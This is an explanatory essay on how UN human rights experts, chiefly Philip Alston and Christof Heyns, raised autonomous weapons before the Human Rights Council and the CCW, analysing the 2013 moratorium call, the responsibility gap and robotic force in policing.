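# The UN Human Rights Council and Autonomous Weapons, 2010–2022

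## How a weapon becomes a matter for the Human Rights Council

The United Nations Human Rights Council is a body of 47 states that meets in Geneva to debate human rights and adopts non-binding resolutions. The General Assembly, in which every UN member has a seat, elects these states. The Council does not usually deal with weapons, but between 2010 and 2016 two independent experts on unlawful killing, Philip Alston and then Christof Heyns, raised the issue of autonomous weapons with UN human rights bodies. States then disputed whether the Council should deal with such weapons at all. In October 2022 the Council adopted Resolution 51/22, which asked its own advisory experts for a study of new military technologies.

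*Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2016) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. With an armed drone, by contrast, a remote operator still picks the target and releases the missile. Three names for autonomous weapons recur in the documents. Heyns wrote of "lethal autonomous robotics" (LARs) in 2013 but was using "autonomous weapons" by 2016, while diplomats in the arms-control talks speak of "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS).

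The forum that takes up a weapon largely determines what states can argue about and what they can achieve. The Council decides by majority and can discuss police use of a weapon as readily as military use, but it cannot make law. The members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 arms treaty, can make law, but only for armed conflict and only if none of them objects.

### From a report to a resolution

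An issue like autonomous weapons usually reaches the Council through a Special Rapporteur, an independent expert whom the Council appoints to examine one theme or one country. Rapporteurs serve for at most six years, and GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, notes that they are not UN staff and receive no pay from the UN. They choose their own subjects within the mandate. Heyns did not need any government's approval for his, which over six years included the death penalty, the safety of journalists, private security guards and autonomous weapons.

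The rapporteur then writes a report. Under Resolution 5/1, which the UN Human Rights Council adopted in 2007, delegations should have each report at least 15 days before they discuss it. The rapporteur presents the report at the session, and states and organisations respond with short statements in what is called the interactive dialogue. Non-member states and non-governmental organisations take part as observers. The questions can cover a wide range of subjects. When Alston appeared in June 2010, Austria and Switzerland asked how to get states to act on recommendations, the United Kingdom asked about Iran's replies to his letters, and Canada asked about research on sexual violence in war, according to ISHR (2010), a Geneva organisation that follows the UN's human rights bodies.

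A dialogue ends without a vote. Unless a state takes the matter further by drafting a resolution, the report remains one expert's opinion and the statements a record of where governments stood that day. Under the 2007 rules, the sponsors of a resolution should hold at least one open informal consultation on the text, and if the resolution goes to a vote, it needs a simple majority of the members present and voting.

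A resolution can commit the Council itself to create or extend a rapporteur's mandate, hold a panel or order a study, but it does not oblige any government to change its conduct. In early 2014, for instance, the Council resolved to hold an expert panel on armed drones, but states did not have to stop using them.

Studies come from the Advisory Committee, a group of 18 independent experts. Resolution 5/1 describes the committee as a think-tank that works at the Council's direction. It may give advice only when the Council requests it, and it may not adopt resolutions or decisions. Some members have resented this. At a meeting in January 2011, one expert likened the committee to an abandoned car stripped for parts, and others complained that they could act only on order, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Advisory Committee discusses impact human* (2011). The committee therefore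 could not study military technology until the Council asked it to in 2022. The committee describes that request as one to examine the human rights implications of these technologies while taking account of discussions elsewhere in the UN.

### A mandate about killing

The rapporteur who raised autonomous weapons holds the mandate on "extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions". The mandate dates from 1982 and was the first rapporteurship devoted to a theme, as Alston noted in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2007). The Commission on Human Rights, which the Council replaced in 2006, created it mainly with political killings in mind, but its scope grew. *Overview of the work done by the Special Rapporteur* (Callamard, 2023) lists what the mandate's holders covered over four decades, including genocide, deaths in custody, police shootings,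 the killing of civilians in armed conflict and targeted killing by drone. Agnès Callamard, who succeeded Heyns, found the mandate's title cumbersome. Alston and Heyns had both preferred the term "unlawful killings".

Heyns's mandate covers weapons only where they affect the right to life. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main treaty on the subject, forbids states to deprive anyone of life "arbitrarily", and Heyns read two duties into this: to prevent arbitrary killing, and to investigate suspicious deaths and hold someone responsible. A new weapon becomes relevant when it makes either duty harder to meet. A state fails in the first duty if it uses a machine that cannot identify whom it may lawfully shoot, and in the second if nobody can establish afterwards who decided to shoot. Heyns described the mandate's central concern as lethal force "by one human being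 against another". Autonomous weapons do not easily fit that description, which is much of the reason they troubled him.

The mandate has little practical power. Heyns sent or co-signed 753 letters to governments in his six years in the role. Governments responded to 47 per cent of them, counting bare acknowledgements of receipt.

### The same shooting in war and at peace

Two bodies of law govern killing by states. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, sets out who and what may be attacked in war and how. International human rights law concerns what states owe to people at all times. An example shows the difference. A marksman on a roof sees a man crossing a square with a rifle on his shoulder. The man is not aiming at anyone and has not noticed the marksman, who shoots him dead.

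If two countries are at war and the man is an enemy soldier, the shot is probably lawful. Humanitarian law lets a combatant attack enemy combatants even when they pose no threat at that moment, unless they have surrendered, been captured or been put out of action by wounds. The marksman must still take care to establish that the man is a combatant and not a civilian, and he must hold his fire if the harm he expects to bystanders would be excessive compared with the military advantage. But on the usual reading of the law, he need not shout a warning or attempt an arrest.

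If the same two men were in a city at peace and the marksman were a police officer, only human rights law would apply, and the shot would almost certainly be unlawful. The UN's Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms, the usual standard for policing, allow intentional lethal use of a firearm only when it is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". Heyns took this to require an imminent danger, with imminence "normally measured in seconds rather than hours". A rifle on a shoulder does not meet that test. The officer's superiors would also have had to plan the operation to avoid a shooting if they could.

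Human rights law therefore protects the person being targeted more strictly than the law of war does. Proportionality also has a different meaning in each. In war it protects bystanders, because the attacker must weigh their expected deaths against the military gain. In policing it protects the suspect as well. Heyns gives the example of a fleeing thief. Even if shooting is the only way to stop the thief, an officer may not do it, because the harm would be out of proportion to the theft.

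The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that the right to life still applies in war, but that the law of armed conflict then decides which killings are "arbitrary". *Unlawful Killings During Armed Conflict*, a compilation of Alston's findings, concludes from this that human rights law and the law of armed conflict are complementary. Alston and Heyns needed this point because without it a human rights expert would have no basis for commenting on killings in war. Much also depends on whether an armed conflict exists, which Heyns called a question of fact. Governments that carry out killings abroad have tended to answer that question in their own favour.

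### The weapons convention

The other forum that could take up the issue was the CCW. Its full title refers to weapons "deemed to be excessively injurious or to have indiscriminate effects", and it is a framework to which states add protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon. The five protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and unexploded munitions left behind by wars. A state joins the convention by accepting at least two protocols and is bound only by those it has accepted.

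The members take decisions by consensus, which in practice means that one determined government can block a new protocol or weaken it. Defenders of the rule argue that a weapons ban is worth little if the countries that make the weapon don't join, and that consensus keeps those countries in the negotiations. In the Human Rights Council, a majority can outvote the military powers but cannot bind them.

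People who wanted the CCW to act on autonomous weapons could point to blinding lasers. In 1995 its members adopted a protocol against lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, before any army had used one on a battlefield. This showed that the convention can act in advance. It is less clear how far the precedent applies to autonomous weapons. Blinding lasers are a narrow category that a drafter can define by their effect, and armies could give them up while keeping lasers for range-finding and guidance. Autonomy, by contrast, is a way of operating that gun towers, aircraft and submarines could all share.

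The CCW also applies only to armed conflict. It first covered wars between states. A 2001 amendment extended it to civil wars for the countries that accept the change, but expressly excludes riots and isolated acts of violence. A police force that bought an autonomous weapon would fall outside the treaty. Heyns argued in 2016 that if the Council ignored such weapons in policing there would be "a clear protection gap", because no other UN body played the same role in policing. He wanted both the Council and the CCW to address their use in war. In his 2014 report to the Council, he welcomed the CCW members' decision to take up autonomous weapons that May, and warned that disarmament talks and human rights debates would each lack the other's perspective.

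### From drones to robots

Work on drones led the executions mandate to autonomous weapons. On 3 November 2002 a missile from a US-controlled Predator drone reportedly killed six men in a car in Yemen, one of them a suspected senior member of al-Qaeda. Asma Jahangir, the Pakistani lawyer who then held the mandate, wrote to the US and Yemeni governments twelve days later. In December Yemen confirmed the attack, named the dead and said it had tried several times to arrest them. In her report to the UN Commission on Human Rights (2003), Jahangir called the strike "a clear case of extrajudicial killing" and warned of an alarming precedent.

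The United States replied in April 2003, in the State Department's *Response to UNHCHR SR Report on Yemen Incident of 3 Nov 2002* (2003). It did not comment on the facts. It argued that it was in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda, that the law of war therefore governed any such operation, and that neither the Commission nor its rapporteur had competence over questions arising under that law. The last step does not clearly follow from the others, because one can accept that the law of war decides whether a killing was arbitrary and still think that a human rights body may ask whether a government observed it. A US diplomat repeated the position in June 2009, under a different president, as Opinio Juris reported in *UN Special Rapporteur to ‘Investigate’ US Drone Strikes* (2009). Alston objected that Washington could escape scrutiny of any killing by assigning it to the "war on terror", as UN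 News reported in *UN independent expert on extrajudicial killings urges action on reported incidents* (2007).

In a study of targeted killings that he gave the Council in 2010, which *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems* reproduces at length, Alston wrote that a missile fired from a drone was no different in law from a soldier's gun or a helicopter's missile. He worried that a state able to kill without risk to its own forces might start to interpret the limits on killing too loosely. He thought a targeted killing by drone outside armed conflict would almost never be lawful.

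Alston went further a few months later. His last report to the General Assembly, *Interim report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2010), contained a long section on "robotic technologies", in which he complained that human rights organisations had barely looked at them. He found this understandable, because floods and massacres seemed more pressing, the technical literature was hard to follow, and anything that resembled science fiction looked out of place in a human rights report.

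The growth Alston described was real. The United States had gone from fewer than 50 unmanned aircraft in 2000 to more than 6,000 in 2008. People still controlled the armed systems, and he wrote that none operating on more than a semi-automated basis had yet been used against targets. But he thought two sentry guns showed where the technology was heading. Israel had mounted remote-controlled machine guns along the Gaza border that a soldier fired from a command centre, and there were plans to remove the soldier from the process. South Korea was testing a gun tower in the demilitarised zone that, according to press accounts, could already fire on its own, although human commanders still made the decision. Much of this evidence came from newspapers, trade journals and military planning papers, so it is better evidence of what armies wanted than of what their machines could do. One forecast he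 cited, that robots would be hunting down enemies with limited supervision by 2015, was plainly too bold.

Alston's concerns began with vocabulary. Some people used "autonomous" for a machine capable of moral reasoning, others for anything that acts without human control, which would include a thermometer. The harder problem was responsibility. When a person fires by remote control, investigators can generally establish who is to blame. If a robot kills civilians unlawfully, it is unclear whether to blame the programmer, the official who approved the program, the commander, or the soldier who could have intervened and did not. Alston reported the roboticist Ronald Arkin's view that machines without fear or anger might obey the law better than soldiers do, and the reply that applying the law takes a kind of judgement that nobody has shown how to program. He did not take a side, but he objected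 to systems that keep no record of what they do, because a state needs such records to reconstruct and investigate a killing.

He doubted the safeguards, too. The US military acknowledged having rushed some unmanned systems into Iraq and Afghanistan to save soldiers' lives, without the usual groundwork for reliability. Human supervision might not help much. Some research had found that operators' performance fell by half on average when they controlled even two unmanned aircraft at once, yet designers were planning for one person to control whole swarms. Insurgents might hack the machines. Leaders who risked no soldiers of their own might also go to war more easily, a temptation he had already seen with drones but on a smaller scale.

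Alston proposed that the UN Secretary-General convene a group of military and civilian officials, lawyers, philosophers, scientists and developers. The group would consider whether unmanned weapons should have to be at least as safe as comparable manned ones, what tests they should pass before use, and how they should record their actions. It could also consider what he called the fundamental question of whether lethal force should ever be fully automated. Alston did not ask for a ban or a moratorium. He granted that robots might spare civilians as well as soldiers, and he wanted designers to build in compliance with the law from the start.

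The proposal went to the General Assembly in New York, not to the Council, and like any rapporteur's recommendation it was not binding. The document is dated 23 August 2010, three weeks after Heyns succeeded Alston as rapporteur.

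## The 2013 report on lethal autonomous robotics

Heyns took up Alston's idea of an expert group in report A/HRC/23/47, dated 9 April 2013, which he presented to the Council on 30 May. The report deals almost entirely with lethal autonomous robotics (LARs). Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic had already published a case against "killer robots" in November 2012, and a coalition of non-governmental organisations began to press for a pre-emptive ban in April 2013, as the clinic recounts in *The Need for New Law to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons*.

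Heyns instead described his report, in paragraph 33, as "a call for pause". He reasoned that people know little about a weapon's risks before it is built, but once armies own it, they and its makers have a stake in keeping it. He thought 2013 might be the best time states would get to act. He first raises doubts that better engineering might resolve, and ends with an objection that no engineering could answer.

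### Humans in, on and out of the loop (paragraphs 37–43)

Heyns defined lethal autonomous robotics (LARs) as he later defined autonomous weapons, and the US Department of Defense and Human Rights Watch accepted that definition. He placed weapons on a scale of human involvement. A person is "in the loop" with an armed drone and "out of the loop" with a LAR. Supervised autonomy falls between them, with the machine picking targets and firing while a person "on the loop" watches and can override it.

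In paragraph 41, Heyns doubted that a human supervisor could override a robot effectively, because the robot may decide in nanoseconds and the supervisor may not have access to the information behind the decision. Heyns considered a supervisor who cannot intervene in time, or cannot tell whether to intervene, to be in effect out of the loop, and therefore classed the weapon as a LAR.

Speed is also a main reason for building these weapons. *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by the American law professors Anderson and Waxman, describes naval defences that target incoming missiles automatically while people monitor them, because people decide too slowly to stop several fast missiles at once. Anderson and Waxman opposed a ban, but their example supports Heyns's argument. If an armed force automates a gun because its sailors are too slow, those sailors can hardly check each shot,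 and can at best switch the gun off after a mistake.

People keep a role in what Heyns called the "wider loop". They set the weapon's goals, decide when to activate it and can deactivate it. He mentioned this only briefly, in paragraph 40, but it complicates his last argument.

### Easier recourse to force (paragraphs 57–62)

Heyns considered whether LARs would make governments quicker to fight, as Alston had feared. Law restrains governments, and so does people's reluctance to die, lose relatives or kill. Machines weaken all of these restraints for the side that sends them. Heyns thought the public might lose interest and leave the use of force to officials as a financial or diplomatic question. He also distrusted the usual comparison between unmanned weapons and "boots on the ground", because where voters would not support an invasion, the alternative to sending robots may be to send nothing.

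In paragraph 59, Heyns considered the objection that the same reasoning would condemn any weapon that protects its user, including the smart bomb. He replied that reducing soldiers' risk differs from abolishing it, because a war in which one side risks only money looks more like one-sided killing. This distinguishes LARs from rifles, but hardly from drones, whose pilots are already safe. Heyns partly conceded this when he wrote that LARs take the problems of drones and high-altitude bombing to their extreme. Anderson and Waxman add that people made similar complaints about submarines and military aircraft, and that the law has never required the two sides to have equal weapons. They answer the charge of unfairness, but they do not show that governments with LARs would go to war as rarely as before.

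In paragraph 61, Heyns wrote that total deaths could rise even if each conflict killed fewer people. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a country that relies on soldiers fights two wars in twenty years, and each kills 10,000 people, for a total of 20,000. Robots reduce the toll to 6,000 per war, but they also make wars so much easier to start that the country fights five in the same period. The total is now 30,000. With a 40 per cent reduction per war, total deaths rise if the number of wars grows by more than two-thirds. Heyns did not estimate how many more wars robots might bring, so his argument shows only that fewer deaths per war would not guarantee fewer deaths overall.

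He was more definite that a weapon able to strike anywhere, even where no communication link exists, would appeal strongly to states that already carry out targeted killings. He also warned, in paragraph 87, that an enemy with no soldiers to shoot at may attack civilians on the side that owns the robots.

### Distinction and proportionality (paragraphs 63–74)

Heyns wrote that states should prohibit LARs if they cannot comply with the law of armed conflict, but he did not demand perfect compliance. He reported the proponents' view that LARs should be compared with the people who would otherwise make the decision, and added that those people do not always set a high standard.

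The rule of distinction forbids attacks on civilians. Heyns thought robots would have difficulty following it because their sensors are crude, they cannot understand context, and the legal definitions are hard to turn into a computer program. A robot might not recognise that a soldier is wounded or trying to surrender. Distinction is even harder in insurgencies, where an observer often has to infer from someone's behaviour whether that person is fighting.

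Heyns contrasted this with the work of Ronald Arkin, the roboticist whom Alston had also cited. Arkin proposed building an "ethical governor" into military robots to keep them within the law. Heyns granted that machines would not kill out of panic or revenge, and that they do not rape. In paragraph 69 he described a soldier who meets a stranger, cannot tell whether he is a combatant, and shoots out of an instinct to survive. A robot could move closer and fire only if the stranger fired at it. Heyns borrowed a phrase from Peter Singer's book *Wired for War* to say that a robot "can shoot second". He noted that if robots proved to obey the law better than soldiers, commanders might have a duty to use them.

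The rule of proportionality looked harder for a machine to apply, because an attacker must weigh the harm to civilians against the value of the target, and that value changes as the fighting goes on. Lawyers explain the rule with phrases such as "common sense" and the "reasonable military commander". Heyns left open whether anyone could program these ideas. He noted a proposal to leave proportionality to commanders, at least at first, and give other parts of the decision to machines.

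Heyns answered in paragraph 74 that LARs would probably comply in some cases and fail in others. A weapon set only to return fire on a traditional battlefield might comply, but one that had to tell a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a combatant in plain clothes might not. Anderson and Waxman thought it a mistake to start from such hard cases, since early autonomous weapons would mostly shoot at missiles or operate where there are few civilians, as in an attack on a submarine. They also imagined a weapon, which someone might soon sell for use in crowded cities, that would attack whatever was firing and could not take bystanders into account. They considered it unlawful. The weapon Heyns thought might comply also returns fire, so whether such a weapon is lawful depends heavily on where a commander uses it.

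In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), Heyns similarly concluded that if a robot stays within the law because no civilians are present, the person who chose the place, not the machine, has distinguished civilians from combatants. He also expected machines to comply in more cases as technology improves. This part of the argument therefore supports limits on where and how armies use LARs better than it supports a permanent ban.

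Some lawyers thought the existing legal limits were enough. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, their response to Heyns on Lawfare, Anderson and Waxman credited Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher of the US Naval War College with showing in detail that the law of armed conflict already sets robust requirements for these weapons. Heyns agreed that the law applied, but he saw wide acceptance that states needed some further control.

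### The responsibility gap (paragraphs 75–81)

A court can try a soldier who murders a civilian, but it cannot usefully try a robot. Alston had named programmers, commanders and soldiers as candidates for blame. Heyns added manufacturers, sellers and political leaders, but none of those he examined fits well.

Command responsibility is hard to apply to robots, although commanders seem the natural people to hold responsible because they already answer for human subordinates, who are also autonomous. A commander is guilty only if he knew or should have known that a subordinate planned a crime and did nothing to prevent it, or if he failed to punish it afterwards. A robot does not plan crimes, and punishing it would achieve nothing. The commander would have to foresee what a complex program might do, and Heyns questioned whether commanders would understand the programming well enough to deserve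 a criminal conviction.

Programmers and manufacturers could be held liable for damages, as the maker of a faulty product is. But courts had barely tested product liability on robots, and so many people contribute to one machine that perhaps none of them understands how its parts interact. Victims would also have to bring the suits themselves, often from another country and without the money to do so.

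Heyns wrote in paragraph 80 that if every candidate for responsibility proved unsuitable, LARs would be used with impunity, and that states should treat a weapon that makes responsibility impossible as unlawful. This conclusion was conditional, and in the next paragraph he suggested ways to close the gap. States could name a responsible person before each use, or fit recorders and review the footage of every lethal use, regardless of who was killed. They could also split responsibility among several people, change the rules on commanders' responsibility, or rely more on the responsibility of the state itself.

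These remedies vary in value. A recorder may show what happened better than a soldier's testimony, but it does not identify who is to blame for an error that nobody could foresee. Naming someone in advance ensures that a person can be held responsible, but that person may have been unable to prevent the death. Heyns acknowledged the risk of splitting the blame in 2017, when he wrote that if everyone is responsible, in effect no one is. State responsibility looks the most workable, since a government can compensate a family without anyone proving which engineer made the mistake, but it will not satisfy those who think someone should be convicted for a war crime. The accountability gap is therefore most serious in criminal law, and states could choose to narrow it.

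### The objection of principle (paragraphs 89–97)

In paragraph 92, Heyns asked whether it might be wrong to let LARs decide whom to kill even if they could obey the law of war and saved lives on average. If so, he wrote, no level of technical competence can justify their use. The rules on distinction and proportionality mainly protect civilians, but this objection would also protect enemy soldiers, whom the law of war allows an army to kill.

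Heyns gave several reasons. A Hague Convention of 1907 requires combatants to have a person in command, and the Martens Clause, a long-standing rule of humanitarian law, requires respect for "the principle of humanity". The philosopher Peter Asaro infers from the law of war that a human being must make the decision to kill, and that any death a machine decides on is therefore arbitrary and violates the right to life. Heyns also appealed to custom, noting that people let machines judge whether a ball is out but not try court cases. He thought someone should have to make the decision to kill and bear its moral burden. He cited a comparison of LARs to the extermination of vermin, and himself used the phrase "mechanized pesticide". Finally, he argued that soldiers sometimes show mercy that the law does not require, which a machine built to meet the legal minimum would never do.

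The objection is formally separate from the doubts about targeting and blame, because Heyns began by assuming that engineers and lawyers had resolved them. His arguments for it are less independent. He argued that people must feel the consequences of killing, and recalled that leaders who had lived through two world wars went on to found the United Nations. This is a claim about what restrains governments from fighting, which he had already made when he discussed the decision to go to war. The point about mercy is partly a prediction about how many people will die, and someone like Arkin could answer it with figures. That leaves Asaro's claim and the feeling that death by machine is a particular indignity. Heyns could not prove either to a reader who cares only about outcomes, and in paragraph 95 he asked such readers not to ignore how strong the intuition is.

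The objection also holds only if the machine makes the decision. In paragraph 94, Heyns asks for a human being "somewhere" to decide on lethal force, and a commander in the wider loop, who sets the goals and switches the weapon on, could claim to have done so. Heyns answered in 2017 that such a commander decides in advance and in the abstract, without knowing the full circumstances at the moment of death. He compared this with a mandatory death penalty, under which a legislature condemns everyone who meets certain criteria and no judge considers the individual. The comparison fits a weapon that searches a wide area for days much better than one that strikes soon after launch at a target a person has picked. Heyns accepted that people could keep enough control over a weapon of the second kind.

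The hardest case is one in which machines clearly outperform people, so refusing to use them means more people die. Anderson and Waxman argue that a ban would risk losing weapons that are more precise and do less harm to nearby civilians. Heyns took the dilemma seriously, and even let his imagined opponent call dignity a vague consideration. He replied that human rights law already rejects some measures that would save lives. It forbids torture, for example, even when torture might reveal where a bomb is. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the defence minister order a hijacked airliner shot down, partly because of the dignity of the people on board.

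These examples show that saving lives does not always take priority, but they don't establish that autonomous weapons belong in the same category as torture. The enemy soldier is a lawful target whether a person or a program launches the missile, and the civilians who would die because of a ban have a right to life too. Heyns added that machines will still make errors, for which nobody may be accountable. This is a fair point, but the objection in principle was supposed to hold without such doubts.

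### What Heyns asked for (paragraphs 109–126)

In paragraph 109, Heyns placed the burden of proof on those who want to use LARs to show that a specific use should be allowed in particular circumstances. He wanted "considerable proof". Unlike a blanket ban, this standard could allow some LARs.

In paragraph 113, Heyns asked the Council to call on every state to declare a moratorium of its own, which would last until states had agreed an international framework. At a minimum, a state would stop testing, making, assembling, acquiring and transferring these weapons, and would neither deploy nor use them. In paragraph 114, he proposed that the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights convene a High Level Panel of experts in fields from robotics and military operations to philosophy. Within a year, the panel would take stock of the technology, assess whether existing law was adequate and propose a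 framework. He also asked states to be more open about their legal reviews of new weapons, and developers to write codes of conduct.

Paragraph 113 does not mention research and development. Heyns seems to have left them out on purpose, because he had included them in paragraph 103 among the activities that arms treaties typically restrict. Paragraph 49 suggests that he did so because people are reluctant to regulate research, given the importance of free scientific study, and because the same robot can defuse a bomb or carry a gun. A state that followed paragraph 113 could have kept designing a LAR but could not have tested it.

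Accounts of the proposed moratorium soon included development, which the report had left out. Heyns's own press release, which Wittes (2013) reproduced in *UN Special Rapporteur Calls for Moratorium on Lethal Autonomous Robots*, called for a pause in "development and deployment". Its list of activities also omitted testing, the one closest to development. The UN News headline, *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*, was similarly broad, and The Washington Times (2013) described a temporary global ban on development. Heyns (2016), in *Extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, also recalled asking for a moratorium on "the development" of autonomous weapons. A moratorium on development would have affected laboratories whose work also has civilian uses, which the report's wording avoided.

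In the Lawfare article, Anderson and Waxman praised Heyns for presenting the other side better than most advocates of a ban, but they thought a moratorium shared many of a ban's defects. They argued that it is hard in practice to tell a highly automated weapon from an autonomous one, that the states most likely to join are those with the least invested in such weapons, and that the states that cause the most concern might cheat. They also objected to giving the High Commissioner a leading role, because they expected states that build the technology to pay more attention to the law of war than to a human rights office. Their point about who would join is hard to dismiss, since paragraph 113 gave a leading military power little reason to stop first, though Heyns could reply that one such power had already taken a step.

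### Directive 3000.09 and what came after

In paragraph 108, Heyns commended the United States for "imposing a form of moratorium" through Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, which the Pentagon had issued in November 2012. As he read it, the directive barred the development and fielding of LARs unless officials followed certain procedures and gave specific approvals. Designers also had to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgement" over the use of force. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic read the policy as a general prohibition on use for five to ten years, with loopholes.

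"Moratorium" was a generous word for the Pentagon's policy, because the Pentagon could still approve a weapon on its own. Heyns wanted states to stop until they had agreed on international rules. But he hoped that the American example would help win support for moratoria elsewhere.

In January 2023 the Department of Defense replaced the original directive with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Breaking Defense reported that the text grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart for officials and a working group to oversee the process, but set no major new limits on development. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official, told the publication that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

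A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. A defence official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". This is wrong in Heyns's terms, because the directive covers weapons that need no further human intervention once activated. The Pentagon is now also organising for such weapons. In December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* on plans for a command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed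 two months earlier.

Heyns wrote in paragraph 45 that no state had yet deployed robots with full lethal autonomy. Whether that was true in 2013 depended on how the term was defined. Anderson and Waxman thought that the Patriot, Phalanx and Iron Dome anti-missile systems already qualified, and Heyns himself listed Israel's Harpy, which finds and destroys radar emitters without further instructions. His statement is easier to defend if it refers to machines that choose human targets.

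CSIS's account of autonomous drones in 2026 is inconsistent. It states that nobody has fielded a truly autonomous drone, one that plans its route, finds its target and chooses how to strike, yet it calls Russia's V2U drone "fully autonomous" and writes that Russia is already fielding such systems in Ukraine. More limited software, which recognises targets and helps with navigation, is clearly routine in Ukraine, where drones carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides. Most unmanned systems still depend on a link to a human operator, which an enemy can jam. In paragraph 53 of his report, Heyns had identified broken links as a reason to build LARs. CSIS argues that Russia learns from every engagement and that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", so it wants the United States to start experimenting with autonomy in its exercises now.

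## Autonomous weapons in policing: the reports of 2014 and 2016

Paragraphs 82–85 of the 2013 report deal with the use of lethal robots outside war. Heyns noted how easily armed drones had spread beyond recognised battlefields, and warned that governments might use robots against their own people, to suppress demonstrations or fight "wars" on drugs. He added that robots do not question their commanders. Over the next three years he worked out how the law on policing would apply to such machines, and by 2016 he had concluded that fully autonomous weapons have no place in police work.

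### The tests for police force

Spagnolo (2017) points out in *Human rights implications of autonomous weapon systems in domestic law enforcement* that human rights law has no specific limits on particular weapons. Whether the police may use a weapon therefore depends on the general rules about force. Heyns set these out in his 2014 report to the UN Human Rights Council, and again in *The proper management of assemblies* (Kiai and Heyns, 2016), a report on protests that he wrote with Maina Kiai, the Special Rapporteur on freedom of peaceful assembly and association. Police must meet all five principles named in the 2016 report: legality, precaution, necessity, proportionality and accountability.

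Legality means that a published national law must authorise the force. That law must also meet international standards, so a government cannot legalise a shooting that breaches those standards by passing a statute.

Precaution covers what the police do before anyone reaches for a weapon, and Heyns thought lawyers often overlooked it. His example was a case the European Court of Human Rights decided against the United Kingdom in 1995. Soldiers had shot a group of terrorists, honestly but wrongly believing the group was about to set off a bomb. The court accepted the soldiers' decision to fire, but found that the poor control and organisation of the whole operation had violated the right to life.

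Necessity is a factual question about whether anything less harmful would have worked. Officers should try persuasion and warnings first, and then use the least force that will do. Proportionality is a value judgement about whether the benefit justifies the harm. Heyns compared necessity to a ladder, with proportionality determining how far up an officer may climb.

The stricter rule in the UN's Basic Principles, which Heyns called the "protect life" principle, allows intentional killing only to save a life.

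In 2014, Heyns wrote that police may use force only against a threat that is seconds away. In his last report to the General Assembly, in September 2016, he limited this requirement to cases in which the officer means to kill. An officer who does not intend to kill may fire at someone who poses a grave threat to life even if the danger is less immediate. This correction makes the law harder to apply to a machine, because the rule now depends on the shooter's intention and a machine has none, so a court would have to look for the intention of whoever set up the machine.

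### A machine that fires rubber bullets into a crowd

Suppose several hundred people are protesting outside a ministry. The police have installed a machine at the gate with cameras and a rubber-bullet launcher, and an officer switched it on in the morning. It plays a recorded warning and then fires at anyone who crosses a painted line. In the afternoon a few people throw bottles, the crowd surges, and a dozen protesters end up over the line.

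A law that allows the machine to fire at everyone past a line would not be a sufficient legal basis, because it authorises force that the other tests forbid. The machine might still formally meet the test of legality if parliament has authorised it and independent experts have tested it.

Whether the police took enough precautions depends mostly on the people around the robot, who can still talk to the organisers and keep an ambulance nearby. The robot has one advantage, since nobody has to shoot to defend it. For the same reason, a bottle that hits it endangers no one and can hardly justify a shot.

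The machine does not meet the requirement of necessity. Kiai and Heyns wrote that police should direct force at individuals who are using violence, or use it to avert an imminent threat. Standing past a line is not violence or an imminent threat, and some of the dozen were pushed across it. An officer could shout again, open a side gate or take someone by the arm, but this machine can only give one warning and use one weapon. In his 2014 report to the General Assembly, Heyns observed that unmanned systems generally do not allow for capture.

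Better sensors would solve part of the problem. With a camera that traced each bottle to its thrower, the machine could fire only at the throwers, perhaps more reliably than a frightened officer could. It would then no longer be firing indiscriminately into a crowd, which Kiai and Heyns consider unlawful in every case. But better sensors would not give the machine a gentler option than shooting. Sensors also detect actions better than intentions, so they may not show whether a man running at the gate is attacking it or escaping the crush. Heyns thought police had to consider intention.

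Even if the machine has found the right man and nothing milder would stop him, someone still has to decide whether stopping him from throwing a bottle is worth the risk of blinding him, which a camera cannot measure. The police could decide beforehand by setting the machine to fire only at a person who is about to stab somebody. This would bring the machine closer to complying with the law, but only because a person had made the judgement in advance for one kind of case.

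Spagnolo doubts that robots can at present assess either necessity or proportionality, and sees this as a major difference from war, where lawyers can still reasonably argue that a machine might learn to tell soldiers from civilians. This objection weakens as the technology improves, but Spagnolo also identifies a problem with improvement that is often overlooked in the argument about sensors. A machine that can assess a scene well enough to avoid wrongful shootings needs a great deal of information about the people in it, which means screening them beforehand and probably profiling them. Protecting life better may therefore mean intruding more on privacy, and biased data could lead the machine to single out particular groups.

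### Less-lethal weapons and remote control

In 2013 Heyns had written only about lethal robots, which left out robots with less-lethal weapons. He corrected this in a footnote to the 2014 General Assembly report, writing that the word "lethal" had unduly restricted the discussion. Police are supposed to use as little force as they can, and many of their weapons are less-lethal ones, such as tear gas and rubber bullets, which are not designed to kill but sometimes do. Amnesty International (2014) had made the same point to the members of the weapons convention that May, when it supported a prohibition covering less-lethal robots both in and out of armed conflict.

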